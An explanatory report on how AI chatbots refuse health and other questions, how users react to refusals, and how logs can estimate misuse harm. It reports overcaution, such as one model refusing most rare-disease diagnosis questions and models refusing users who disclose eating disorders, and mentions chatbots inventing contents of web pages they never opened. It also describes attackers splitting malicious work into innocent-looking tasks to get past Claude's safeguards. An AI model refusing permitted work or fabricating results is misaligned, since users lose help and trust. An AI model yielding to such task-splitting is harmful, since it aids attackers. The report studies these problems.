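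### Refusals, warnings, referrals and vague answers

Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with their blood pressure tablets. The model refuses if it declines to discuss medicines. It gives a warning if it says it isn't a doctor and then answers, and a referral if it tells the person to ask a pharmacist. It gives a vague answer if it discusses drug interactions in general without addressing these two drugs.

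When a warning or referral comes with an answer, the user loses nothing. A vague answer, or a referral without an answer, may be as frustrating as a refusal, but a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help" will probably miss both.

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in AI answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

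The decline was less steady than these figures suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 average was 7.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash alone had a rate of 57.2%. If the nine models from that year count equally, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for about 85% of the average, and the other eight already averaged close to 1%.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so models may still give it as often as before. They also did not measure refusals. They did find that by early 2025, answers to ordinary medical questions seldom included a statement that the chatbot wasn't a doctor. The researchers consider this dangerous, because users may mistake a fluent answer for professional advice.

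### How often models refuse

Several tests from 2026 found almost no refusals of ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages, and counted a refusal only if the model declined and gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini refused 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Of GPT-4o's 16 refusals, 14 were in Swahili or Zulu, so they may have had more to do with the language than with the medical content.

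*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested how models handle false medical evidence. A language model checked 1,600 of the answers and found no refusals, even for potentially hazardous questions. The check counted answers that gave only general safety advice as refusals, since a narrower definition could have missed many evasive answers. The required answer format may have discouraged refusals, and patients don't normally specify one.

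Recorded refusals were rare even in conversations about mental health, where they might seem more likely. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 such conversations, and 18 of the models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 (1.6%), mainly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written as if by a clinician. Claude Fable 5 refused 3 (0.5%), all related to conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. The count seems to include only empty answers that the provider marked as refusals, so it may have missed written refusals and answers that gave only a hotline number.

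All these tests used prepared questions, and the conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* were synthetic. The questions also went directly to the models, while a company's app may add its own instructions and filters. Still, the refusal rates are so low that over-refusal is unlikely to be a common problem for people with ordinary health questions.

### Claude Fable 5 and questions about biology

The large exception comes from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), for which Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave Fable 5 thousands of biomedical test questions soon after its release in June 2026.

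| Test | What it asks for | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnoses of rare diseases | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Interpretation of tissue images | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Conclusions from research abstracts | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Answers to medical licensing questions | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Answers to specialist exam questions | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Answers to specialist questions about images | 8.0% |

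These refusals add up to 1,945, the total for all eight tests, so Fable 5 refused none of the 429 questions in the two radiology tests. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused between 0% and 0.4% of the questions in the text tests.

On MedQA, 92% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45% of the answered ones. A safeguard against the misuse of biology that also blocks medical questions could explain this, though the tests can't confirm it. *RefusalBench* (2026) found something similar in biological research, where Claude Opus 4.7 refused 12 harmless prompts in 92% of attempts.

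Most patients don't ask licensing questions, and Fable 5 refused only 3 of the 610 mental health conversations. The RareBench result is more worrying because its cases include many severe metabolic disorders in children, and a parent with a list of symptoms could plausibly be refused too. But the researchers used lists of formal clinical terms, which few parents would type. When the researchers reworded the prompt to remove its clinical role, the model still refused 91% of the cases it had refused before.

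The effect on users also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers when a request to Fable 5 is blocked. This fallback never happened in Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, which used the developer API.

### Eating disorders

Restrictions are easier to find in questions about eating disorders. For *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,712 prompts that combined a statement about the user with a request. Some statements were neutral, while others revealed an eating disorder or gave a possible cover story, such as asking for a friend. The requests ranged from ordinary food questions to very restrictive diet plans.

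In Gemma 2, one of the three small open-weight models in the study, refusals depended heavily on the statement and hardly at all on the request. The model refused 94% of ordinary requests that came with a risky statement, such as someone who says they have anorexia asking whether they can eat butter. It refused only 2% of restrictive requests that came with a neutral statement. Users who disclosed their illness were therefore much less likely to get an answer than those who hid it.

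The figures for the other two models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, are less reliable. According to a program, Qwen refused 70% of the prompts in which both parts were risky. But a clinician reviewed a sample of 268 answers, and none of the 22 that Qwen gave to such prompts was a full refusal. That would be almost impossible by chance if the program were right. Llama's figures have a similar problem.

The clinician's ratings support caution, since she judged only 44.7% of the sampled answers safe. For restrictive requests with a neutral statement, she rated 71% of each model's answers unsafe, but she rated every full refusal in the sample safe. "Safe" means only that the answer was unlikely to do harm. Someone with anorexia whose question about butter is refused may still skip the meal, and the clinicians who advised the team warned that refusing is not enough by itself.

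These results come from synthetic prompts and small models from 2024, so they don't show what people with eating disorders experience on ChatGPT or Claude today.

### Drug use, self-harm and sexual health

*HealthBench-Psych* includes 31 conversations about substance use and 19 about suicide or self-harm, and 18 of the 20 models refused none of them. But with only 19 conversations, a model that refused one in ten would still have about a 14% chance of refusing none. The synthetic conversations may also be milder than the ones that trigger restrictions.

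Questions about drugs can be entirely medical or close to requests for help with a crime. Dosage information that could help someone who already uses a drug avoid an overdose could also help someone poison themselves or another person. Such questions are dual-use, like many in computer security, but the person most at risk is often the person asking.

HealthChat-11K is a poor source on sexual health. The team first dropped every conversation labeled toxic, so a frank question about pain during sex could have been lost before anyone checked whether it was about health. The next filter made an exception for clinical language, but this applied only to the conversations that remained.

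### When a model mistakes a user for a risk

A low refusal rate can still affect many people. If each conversation had a 0.5% chance of a refusal, about 39% of users would be refused at least once over 100 conversations.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal. The team then interviewed 6 users and 10 professionals. The study defined refusals broadly to include changing the subject, so its results can't be compared directly with the refusal rates from tests.

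Several users felt that the chatbot had wrongly treated them as a risk. One was describing how alcohol affected him more as he got older when he received a message that the chatbot could not give medical advice. He no longer felt that it was on his side and worried about what would happen to the information he had shared. Another was discussing a prayer when the chatbot told her it could not break curses, which she had not asked it to do.

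Referrals caused problems too. A woman with a disability found suggestions to go for a walk insensitive, and worried that calling a crisis line could bring police to her home. A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right.

The professionals mostly favoured sending people in crisis to human care, because nobody can be sure how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's answer. But they also saw how a refusal could hurt. One said that giving only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". She understood why a model would decline to tell a user where to find methamphetamine, but she would first ask what the person hoped to get from it. Another said clinicians assess suicide risk step by step, asking about a plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts.

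In the survey, participants rated examples of refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the neutral 4, even though the examples came largely from complaints in the news and on Reddit. The interviews are good evidence that refusals can hurt people who meant no harm, but 6 volunteers can't show how often this happens.

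### The case for caution

A wrong answer can do more damage than a refusal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and changes in blood pressure as minor, and that he delayed treatment for about six weeks before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. Even if his allegations are true, a single case can't show how often chatbots give dangerous reassurance. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong.

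If his account is accurate, a refusal might have sent him to a doctor sooner. An answer that explained the possible causes and told him to get examined urgently might have done the same, and would have been more useful to him. So the case is a stronger argument for better answers and clear referrals than for refusing questions about symptoms.

Test results are also a reason for caution about mental health. The best model in *HealthBench-Psych* scored 0.63 out of 1 on criteria written by physicians. Models lose points for leaving out something useful as well as for giving bad advice, so the score is not an error rate. Flathers and colleagues found that the latest releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot scored slightly below their predecessors.

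Some of the caution with people in crisis is also legally required. California requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage the kind of standard messages their participants found dismissive. But a provider could comply and still continue the conversation.

Minors are harder to accommodate because a chatbot often can't tell how old someone is. Pucci and colleagues point out that teenagers with eating disorders are less likely to tell an adult or a doctor, and cite press reports of Character.AI characters that promoted anorexia to young users. This supports stricter limits on dieting advice where a user may be a child. It is a weaker reason to refuse questions about symptoms or contraception, since a teenager who is afraid to ask an adult may have few other sources of help. We can't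 determine from these studies how to balance these risks, because the Rutgers figures and Tang's study cover only adults, and Pucci's prompts did not mention age.

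## What do users do after a refusal?

After a refusal, most people send nothing more in that conversation, and those who continue usually ask for the same thing again. The most detailed evidence comes from about 22,000 refused conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, where users sent another message about 14% of the time. But many people also stop after a helpful answer, so the 14% doesn't show how many users left because of the refusal.

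### How researchers count refusals

The simplest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to". O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 450 WildChat conversations about Python programming this way and found a refusal in 138 of them (30.7%). The team had picked the 450 from 11,429 conversations because the user seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do, such as open a web page, run code or draw a picture. The figure is therefore not the refusal rate for programming questions in general, and most of the refusals were probably capability refusals.

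Even for these impossible requests, the 30.7% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the search misses chatbots that admit their limits in wording it doesn't look for. It could be too high because, for requests to calculate something, run code or produce a picture, the team left out users who seemed happy to get a program instead. The rate also depended on how easily the chatbot could fake a result. It refused in 63% of conversations about pictures and other non-text output, but in only 25% of those that needed internet access, where it sometimes described pages it had never opened.

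Phrase searches pick up some answers that are not refusals, as they did in the student security competition. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) labeled 3,500 answers from Chatbot Arena by hand. The answers came in pairs, and at least one in each pair contained a typical refusal phrase, so at least half the answers had one. Only 35% were refusals, which means at least 30% of the answers with such a phrase must have been something else, such as a caveat followed by real help.

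Many researchers now use a language model instead of keyword matching to find refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that this worked better. Its researchers ran the model twice on each answer and counted it as a refusal if either result was "yes". This catches more refusals but produces more false alarms.

The definition of refusal matters as well as the method. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies an answer by what it delivers, because models sometimes state a refusal and then do the task anyway. It also records the reason given for each refusal: the model can't do the task, its rules forbid it, or the request is wrong. The study sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 recent models, most of which mainly gave moral reasons for refusing. The stated reason is not always the real one. For instance, in one of O'Brien's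 conversations, the chatbot called a web-scraping request unethical and against OpenAI's policies, but the actual obstacle was its lack of internet access.

### How RAW measures the effect of a refusal

Simply comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading, because the two groups asked for different things. Suppose 60% of people with mild requests and 20% of people with risky requests send another message, whatever the model does. If 80 of 100 refused requests are risky, 28 of the 100 users send another message (16 with risky requests and 12 with mild ones). If only 20 of 100 answered requests are risky, 52 do. The refused users are 24 percentage points less likely to send another message, even though the refusals had no effect.

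Kireyev's method, RAW (short for "Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), deals with this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' answers. It has four steps:

1. Take the English conversations with one model and keep those whose opening message carries at least a slight moderation risk.
2. Label the model's first answer as a refusal or not.
3. Record whether the user then sends another message.
4. Compare the refused conversations with ones that began with a near-identical message but got an answer.

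One request for the plot of a cartoon episode appears ten times in the conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused it nine times and wrote the plot once. The wording was identical each time, so the difference came from chance.

The effect that Kireyev estimates is the change in continuation among the conversations that the model refused. As a formula:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

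T = 1 means that the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. E is the average. Nobody can observe what a refused user would have done after an answer, so refused users have to be compared with users who sent near-identical prompts and got an answer.

Suppose a model refuses 100 people and answers 100 others who sent the same prompts. If 40 of the refused users continue and 50 of the answered users do, τ is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. The refusals lowered the share of users who continued by 10 percentage points, so of the 60 refused users who stopped, 10 did so because of the refusal and 50 would have stopped anyway.

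Most real prompts have no exact match, so the main estimate uses all the conversations. A statistical model uses the text of the opening message and its moderation score to predict how likely each user would be to continue after an answer. For one refused request for the cartoon plot, the model predicted a 29% chance. The user stopped, so that conversation counts as −0.29. If the user had continued, it would have counted as +0.71. The estimate is the average of these values over all refused conversations, corrected for the model's prediction errors in similar conversations that got an answer.

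This works only if the text and the score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. Identical prompts come close to meeting that condition. When prompts are only similar, a small difference in wording might both trigger the refusal and reflect a more determined user. Kireyev calculated that, for 6 of the 13 main estimates, a hidden difference like this would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn at least one of the matched comparisons. The other seven estimates are easier to overturn.

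### How much refusals reduce continuation

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models. Four appear in two sets of conversations, which makes 19 estimates. Thirteen of these, covering 11 models, met his standard for precision. The WildChat conversations come from either a general sample or a set chosen for moderation risk.

| Model | Conversations | Effect of a refusal, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
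|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, chosen for risk | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, chosen for risk | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, chosen for risk | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
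| GPT-4o | WildChat, chosen for risk | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, chosen for risk | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, chosen for risk | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13B, without chat training | LMSYS-Chat-1M | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, chosen for risk | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

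Seven of the estimates show a loss, from 2.9 to 17.4 points, and six show no clear effect. Among those six, the interval for GPT-4.1-mini is so narrow that any loss was probably under one point, but the data for GPT-3.5 Turbo are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Kireyev selected the 13 estimates before adjusting for multiple conversations by the same person, and the adjustment made some of the intervals much wider.

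Kireyev's figures imply that about 34% of the users whom the March 2023 GPT-4 refused would have continued if it had answered, but only about 17% did. The refusals therefore roughly halved the number who continued.

A raw comparison can greatly overstate the effect of refusals. With Koala-13B, an open-weight model, about 8% of refused users continued, compared with about 29% of those who got an answer. But Koala mostly refused the kinds of prompts after which people tend to stop anyway. Kireyev's adjustment implies that only about 11% of the refused users would have continued after an answer, so the refusals account for only about 3 points of the 21-point gap.

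The two results for GPT-4o, a loss of 7.6 points in the general sample and 2.9 in the risky one, are harder to explain. Both cover only prompts with some moderation risk, and the typical risk score was slightly higher in the general sample, so riskier prompts don't explain the smaller loss in the risky sample. Part of the difference comes from the share of people who would have continued after an answer, which was about 18% in the general sample and 10% in the risky one. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are. That is plausible, but the intervals for the two results overlap, so some or all of the difference could be chance.

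The loss also shrank with each newer GPT-4 version, from 17.4 points for the first of the three dated versions to 9.8 for the last. Refusals may have improved, or WildChat's users may have changed over those ten months. These intervals overlap too.

Most of the losses don't depend on how Kireyev labeled refusals. When he used only the WildGuard classifier's labels, six of the seven losses remained clear. The exception was Vicuna-13B, whose loss fell from 7.1 points to 1.8.

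The method works worst for the strictest models. Llama-2-13B-chat refused so predictably that few similar prompts got an answer, leaving little to compare. Kireyev also warns against applying the figures to consumer products, which have different users.

### What people write when they continue

Kireyev also used a language model to classify the messages people sent next, excluding blank ones. The table covers 2,651 messages sent after a refusal and a sample of 1,987 sent after an answer.

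| What the next message did | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or reworded the request (or refined it, after an answer) | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalated or tried to override the model's rules | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanked the model or made small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Something else | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Most users stopped after a refusal. Of the messages that did follow one, 78% retried the request or escalated, which amounts to about 9% of all refused conversations. Only about 1% of refused conversations contained a complaint, so a provider that relied on complaints to find bad refusals would miss nearly all the people affected.

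RAW counts these retries as continuing, so fewer people carried on contentedly after a refusal than the continuation rates suggest.

Persistent users also explain the odd result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where refusals seemed to increase continuation by 8.2 points. Blank messages, which count as continuing, made up 41% of all messages after a refusal in this group, compared with at most 5.5% in any other set. Of the non-blank messages, 78% retried or escalated, which was similar to the other sets. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the increase shrank to 1.9 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. He attributes the original figure to people who tried to get past refusals, out of either determination or curiosity about the model.

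Some people who seem to leave may also be retrying. In the three largest WildChat sets, both prompts came from the same IP address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs, so people were often sending nearly the same prompt in separate conversations. One user asked the same question twice in a month, about making a Second World War game. GPT-4 Turbo refused it once and answered it once, and the user continued only after the answer. RAW counts the refused conversation as one where the user stopped, but if the refusal came first, the user may have retried in a new chat.

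The 9% therefore excludes retries in new chats. These may be common, since Deshmukh and colleagues found that users often sent sensitive story prompts again after a refusal.

### How people vote on refusals

Pasch analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes, each on answers to a single prompt, and used a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones. These correspond roughly to policy and capability refusals.

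| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters preferred an ethical refusal to the other model's response in only 8% of cases. They declared a tie in 41%, probably often because both models had refused, and preferred the other response in the remaining 51%.

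Pasch suggests that people resent ethical refusals more than technical ones because they can seem patronising. The quality of the competing answer may also matter. If one model can't look up today's gold price, the price the other gives may be made up, and some voters will notice. But a voter who asked for a rude joke may get exactly what they wanted from the model that didn't refuse.

Voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged the prompt and 7% if it had not. They won 15% of the time when the prompt was flagged as involving illegal activity. But 70% of ethical refusals responded to unflagged prompts, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of these were probably over-refusals, though an unflagged request isn't necessarily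 harmless.

The votes provide little evidence about sexual content, which makes up most of the restricted requests in WildChat. Refusals of prompts flagged as sexual won 5% of the time, but that is only about two of 42 votes.

These results are good evidence that people dislike refusals when they can see an alternative, but weaker evidence of how much they care. Voting takes almost no effort, and visitors who were only testing which model would comply would vote for the one that did.

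### Does better wording help?

Longer refusals did better in the votes. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. Kireyev found a similar pattern for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, where short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, although the intervals for the two estimates overlap. Neither result shows that length itself helps, since longer refusals may contain something useful, or the model may write more when the request is milder.

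An experiment can separate the wording from the request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 people prepared answers to ambiguous questions and collected 3,840 ratings. (This is not the Zheng whose team compiled LMSYS-Chat-1M.) Before each question, participants read a harmless or harmful motive that they were supposed to imagine having. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The answer then took one of five forms:

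- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- a partial answer, with general information but no usable details and no mention of refusing
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Flat refusals got the worst reactions. Partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. Overall, reactions depended most on whether the answer matched what participants had expected, and the assigned motive made little difference.

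The advantage of partial answers may be smaller in real use. Zheng and colleagues describe them as deliberately vague, and participants rated them immediately, without having to use the information. Someone who needed the missing details would soon notice that they weren't there, and might be more annoyed than by an honest refusal. The participants were also playing a role, saw only one answer to each question and all lived in the United States.

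Explanations seem to help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated 18 prepared answers to general questions. The answers included zero, two or four refusals, depending on the group. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. Adding a short reason raised it to 1.91 in the group that saw two refusals, but only to 1.41 in the group that saw four, an increase that could be due to chance.

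The refusals in this experiment were capability refusals, because the system had found too little information or conflicting information. If people react to policy refusals in the same way, explanations would least help the users who need them most, such as a hobbyist erotica writer who gets refusals all the time.

The participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. The refusals didn't make the system's other answers seem more reliable. This is a reason to be careful with satisfaction as a measure of what is good for users, because people can prefer an answer they have some reason to doubt. The participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose from a mistake.

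### What does it mean when someone leaves?

A log can't show whether a person who stops after a refusal is annoyed, has dropped the idea, has gone to another model or was only testing the chatbot. If they went to another model, the demand still exists and another service now meets it. If they dropped the idea, the demand may have been weak, or they may not have known where else to go. If they were only testing, there was no demand for the content.

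Following users over time helps only a little. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with capability refusals, checking whether people who had expected something the chatbot couldn't do expected it again in a later conversation. Of the 144 IP addresses from which someone had expected internet access, 26 (18%) had more than one such conversation. All 62 conversations in which someone asked for a picture or other non-text output came from different addresses, so nobody seems to have tried that in more than one conversation.

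The refusals may have taught people what the chatbot couldn't do. Users can see when a request for a picture fails, but they have no reason to stop asking about web pages if the chatbot invents the contents. Alternatively, people who wanted pictures may have left for a service that could make them. O'Brien's team could not tell which explanation was right. Similarly, people who stop asking for erotica or exploits after a policy refusal may have learned what the chatbot won't do, or they may have gone elsewhere.

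Votes don't show what users do after a refusal either. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same website to model which answers people prefer, and then to analyse how moderation policies affect the market shares of proprietary and open models. This analysis can suggest where users might go if they acted on their preferences. But switching takes more effort than voting, and a person may prefer the permissive answer and still keep using the chatbot they already have.

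## What can the logs say about harm?

Conversation logs record what people ask for and how models answer, but rarely what people do with the answers. The logs can help researchers estimate how many requests have a harmful aim, but they can't show how much harm the answers cause, because that depends on what happens after the conversation and on what the user could have done without the model's help.

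### From flagged requests to harm

People who discuss misuse often confuse four quantities:

1. flagged requests, which a classifier has labeled as sexual, violent, hateful or similar
2. requests with a harmful aim, such as hurting or defrauding someone
3. harmful requests answered, meaning those the model actually helped with
4. harm caused, meaning damage that would not have happened without the answers

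Suppose a classifier flags 40,000 of a million requests, and 2% of those, or 800, have a harmful aim. It misses another 700 harmful requests because the users worded them politely. If the model answers 60% of these 1,500 harmful requests, it gives 900 answers. If one in 20 of those answers lets someone do damage they could not have done otherwise, the result is 45 cases of harm. There are nearly 900 times as many flags as cases of harm, and the flags don't show how serious the harm was.

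Real logs supply only some of these numbers. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zeng and colleagues found that 3.65% of user turns had at least one moderation flag. Their own word list for abuse and override attempts matched 2.12% of user turns, or 31,755, but the moderation classifier labeled only 3,240 of those as harassment. After correcting for false alarms, the team estimated that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of their turns. That estimate doesn't measure harmful intent, since someone can insult a chatbot without wanting to hurt another person.

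The team also checked 29 turns that neither method had flagged and found that 4 should have been flagged. The true share of unflagged turns that should have been flagged could be from about 5% to 31%. If the 29 turns were typical, even 5% would mean the two methods missed about as many turns as they flagged. Zeng and colleagues warn against applying any of these rates to chatbots in general, because many visitors to that website came to test the models. The public version of WildChat-4.8M is even less suitable, because it leaves out the flagged conversations.

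Logs are better at showing how many harmful requests the model answered, because they contain the answers. But a simple count can still mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that used Claude to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the operators divided the job into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. Anyone who looked only at the 90% refusal rate would therefore greatly underestimate how much Claude helped them.

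### When is refusing worthwhile?

A provider deciding whether to refuse a kind of request has to weigh the harm that refusals would prevent against the help that legitimate users would lose. This depends on four things:

- p, the share of the requests that have a harmful aim
- u, the chance that the answer makes the difference, so that the damage happens with it but not without it
- d, the damage in such a case
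- v, the value that a legitimate user loses when the model refuses

Suppose the model gets N requests of this kind. If it answers them all, N × p of the answers go to people with a harmful aim. A share u of those answers makes the difference, so the expected damage is N × p × u × d. If the model refuses them all, the other N × (1 − p) users lose v each. N appears on both sides and cancels out, so refusing is worthwhile when:

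p × u × d > (1 − p) × v

The product u × d is the marginal harm of answering one harmful request, meaning the harm the answer adds beyond the harm the user could have done without it.

For example, let p be 1%, u be 5% and v be 1. The left side is 0.0005 × d and the right side is 0.99, so the damage, d, must be more than 1,980 times as bad as one refusal of a legitimate user. If a refusal wastes ten minutes of that user's time, the damage has to be worse than 330 hours of lost time. A serious fraud could easily do that much damage, but a rude message would not.

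The threshold changes a great deal with p and u, as this table shows for v = 1:

| Share with a harmful aim (p) | Answer makes the difference half the time (u = 50%) | u = 5% | u = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 180 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 198 | 1,980 | 19,800 |
| 0.1% | 1,998 | 19,980 | 199,800 |

Logs provide some information about p, because a researcher can read the request and any later messages, and people sometimes state their purpose. But users with a harmful aim have good reason to hide it, and an honest novelist's request can look like a criminal's. Logs also give a few hints about v. Someone who retries a refused request probably cared about it, but the logs don't show how much the answer was worth to them.

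The logs contain almost no information about u or d. To estimate u, a researcher needs to know what the same person would have managed with a search engine, a book or another model. Estimating d requires following the consequences, which usually happen long after the last message. Both estimates have to come from other evidence, such as police records or experiments that give people the same task with and without a model.

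### Three calculations about rare misuse

In the WildChat security study by Kim and colleagues, 0.87% of prompts concerned security or privacy, and 6.9% of the 450 that the researchers read were harmful or offensive. Multiplying the two gives about six prompts in 10,000, but this isn't a valid misuse rate because the researchers read equal numbers of prompts from categories of very different sizes and left out conversations labeled toxic. The figure also excludes misuse unrelated to security, such as propaganda.

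A narrow rule is much easier to defend than a broad one, because p depends heavily on how broadly a provider defines a "kind" of request. Taken at face value, the same numbers put p at 0.06% for all prompts, 6.9% for security prompts and 22% for prompts about breaking into systems (11 of the 50 that the researchers read). With u at 5% and v at 1, the damage would have to exceed about 33,000 to justify refusing all prompts, 270 for security prompts and 71 for prompts about break-ins.

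When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can refuse mostly legitimate ones. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful, and a filter refuses 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 refusals, or about 8%, would be correct.

A provider might still want this filter. It prevents 90 × u × d in damage, while the loss to legitimate users is 999 × v. With u at 5% and v at 1, the filter is worthwhile if d exceeds 222, whereas refusing all the requests would be worthwhile only if d exceeded 19,980. The filter can therefore do more good than harm even if people who collect examples of silly refusals are right that most refusals are mistakes.

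The third calculation concerns misuse so rare that it may not appear in a log. Suppose researchers check a million independent requests and find no case of some grave misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. If the true rate were 3 per million, the chance of finding no case would be (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000, or about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the researchers can't rule out a rate that high. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would mean 7,500 cases daily.

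These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But real logs support even weaker conclusions, because their requests are not independent. A few heavy users wrote much of WildChat, so a million conversations come from far fewer than a million people. If each of the roughly 200,000 IP addresses counts as one user, finding no dangerous person would not rule out a rate of 15 per million users. Someone planning a serious crime would also have reason to avoid a website that publishes its users' chats.

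### Less-restricted models in criminal services

Researchers can also look for services that criminals might use, rather than at requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues searched Hugging Face for models without effective safeguards. Many model pages don't mention safeguards but do list the earlier models and training data used to build the model, so the researchers connected these into a network. They labeled 2,436 models as censored or uncensored, then trained a program to predict the labels of the rest from their descriptions and connections.

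The team collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and the program identified 11,598 of them as uncensored. The team tested 84 of these with 55 harmful prompts each. The 84 models answered 69% of the prompts without a standard refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 censored models.

Some models are called "uncensored" here even though nobody deliberately removed their refusals. The most popular model on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model released without moderation. The ten most downloaded models account for almost half of all downloads, and the top five are all general-purpose models from Mistral or the GPT-Neo family. The list's download totals are therefore weak evidence of how many people want a model for crime, or even want one with fewer restrictions.

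The team then looked for applications built on these models. It found 52 on the web, of which 37 offered sexual roleplay, 15 general uncensored chat, 10 hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling (some offered more than one). It found another 229 on GitHub, most with harmless purposes. It considered 14 of these malicious, all for roleplay or storytelling that it classed as unsafe for work. One of the 14 imitated Hitler and could produce hateful speeches.

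Lin and colleagues count sexual roleplay and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, along with hacking and malicious code. This is right for material involving minors, which some of the services offered and which stays prohibited, but it makes little sense for erotica about adults. They mention "hundreds of malicious applications" in their summary, but their detailed counts add up to 57, only 10 of which offered hacking or malicious code. Some of the 10 may have legitimate customers, because professional security testers need similar tools.

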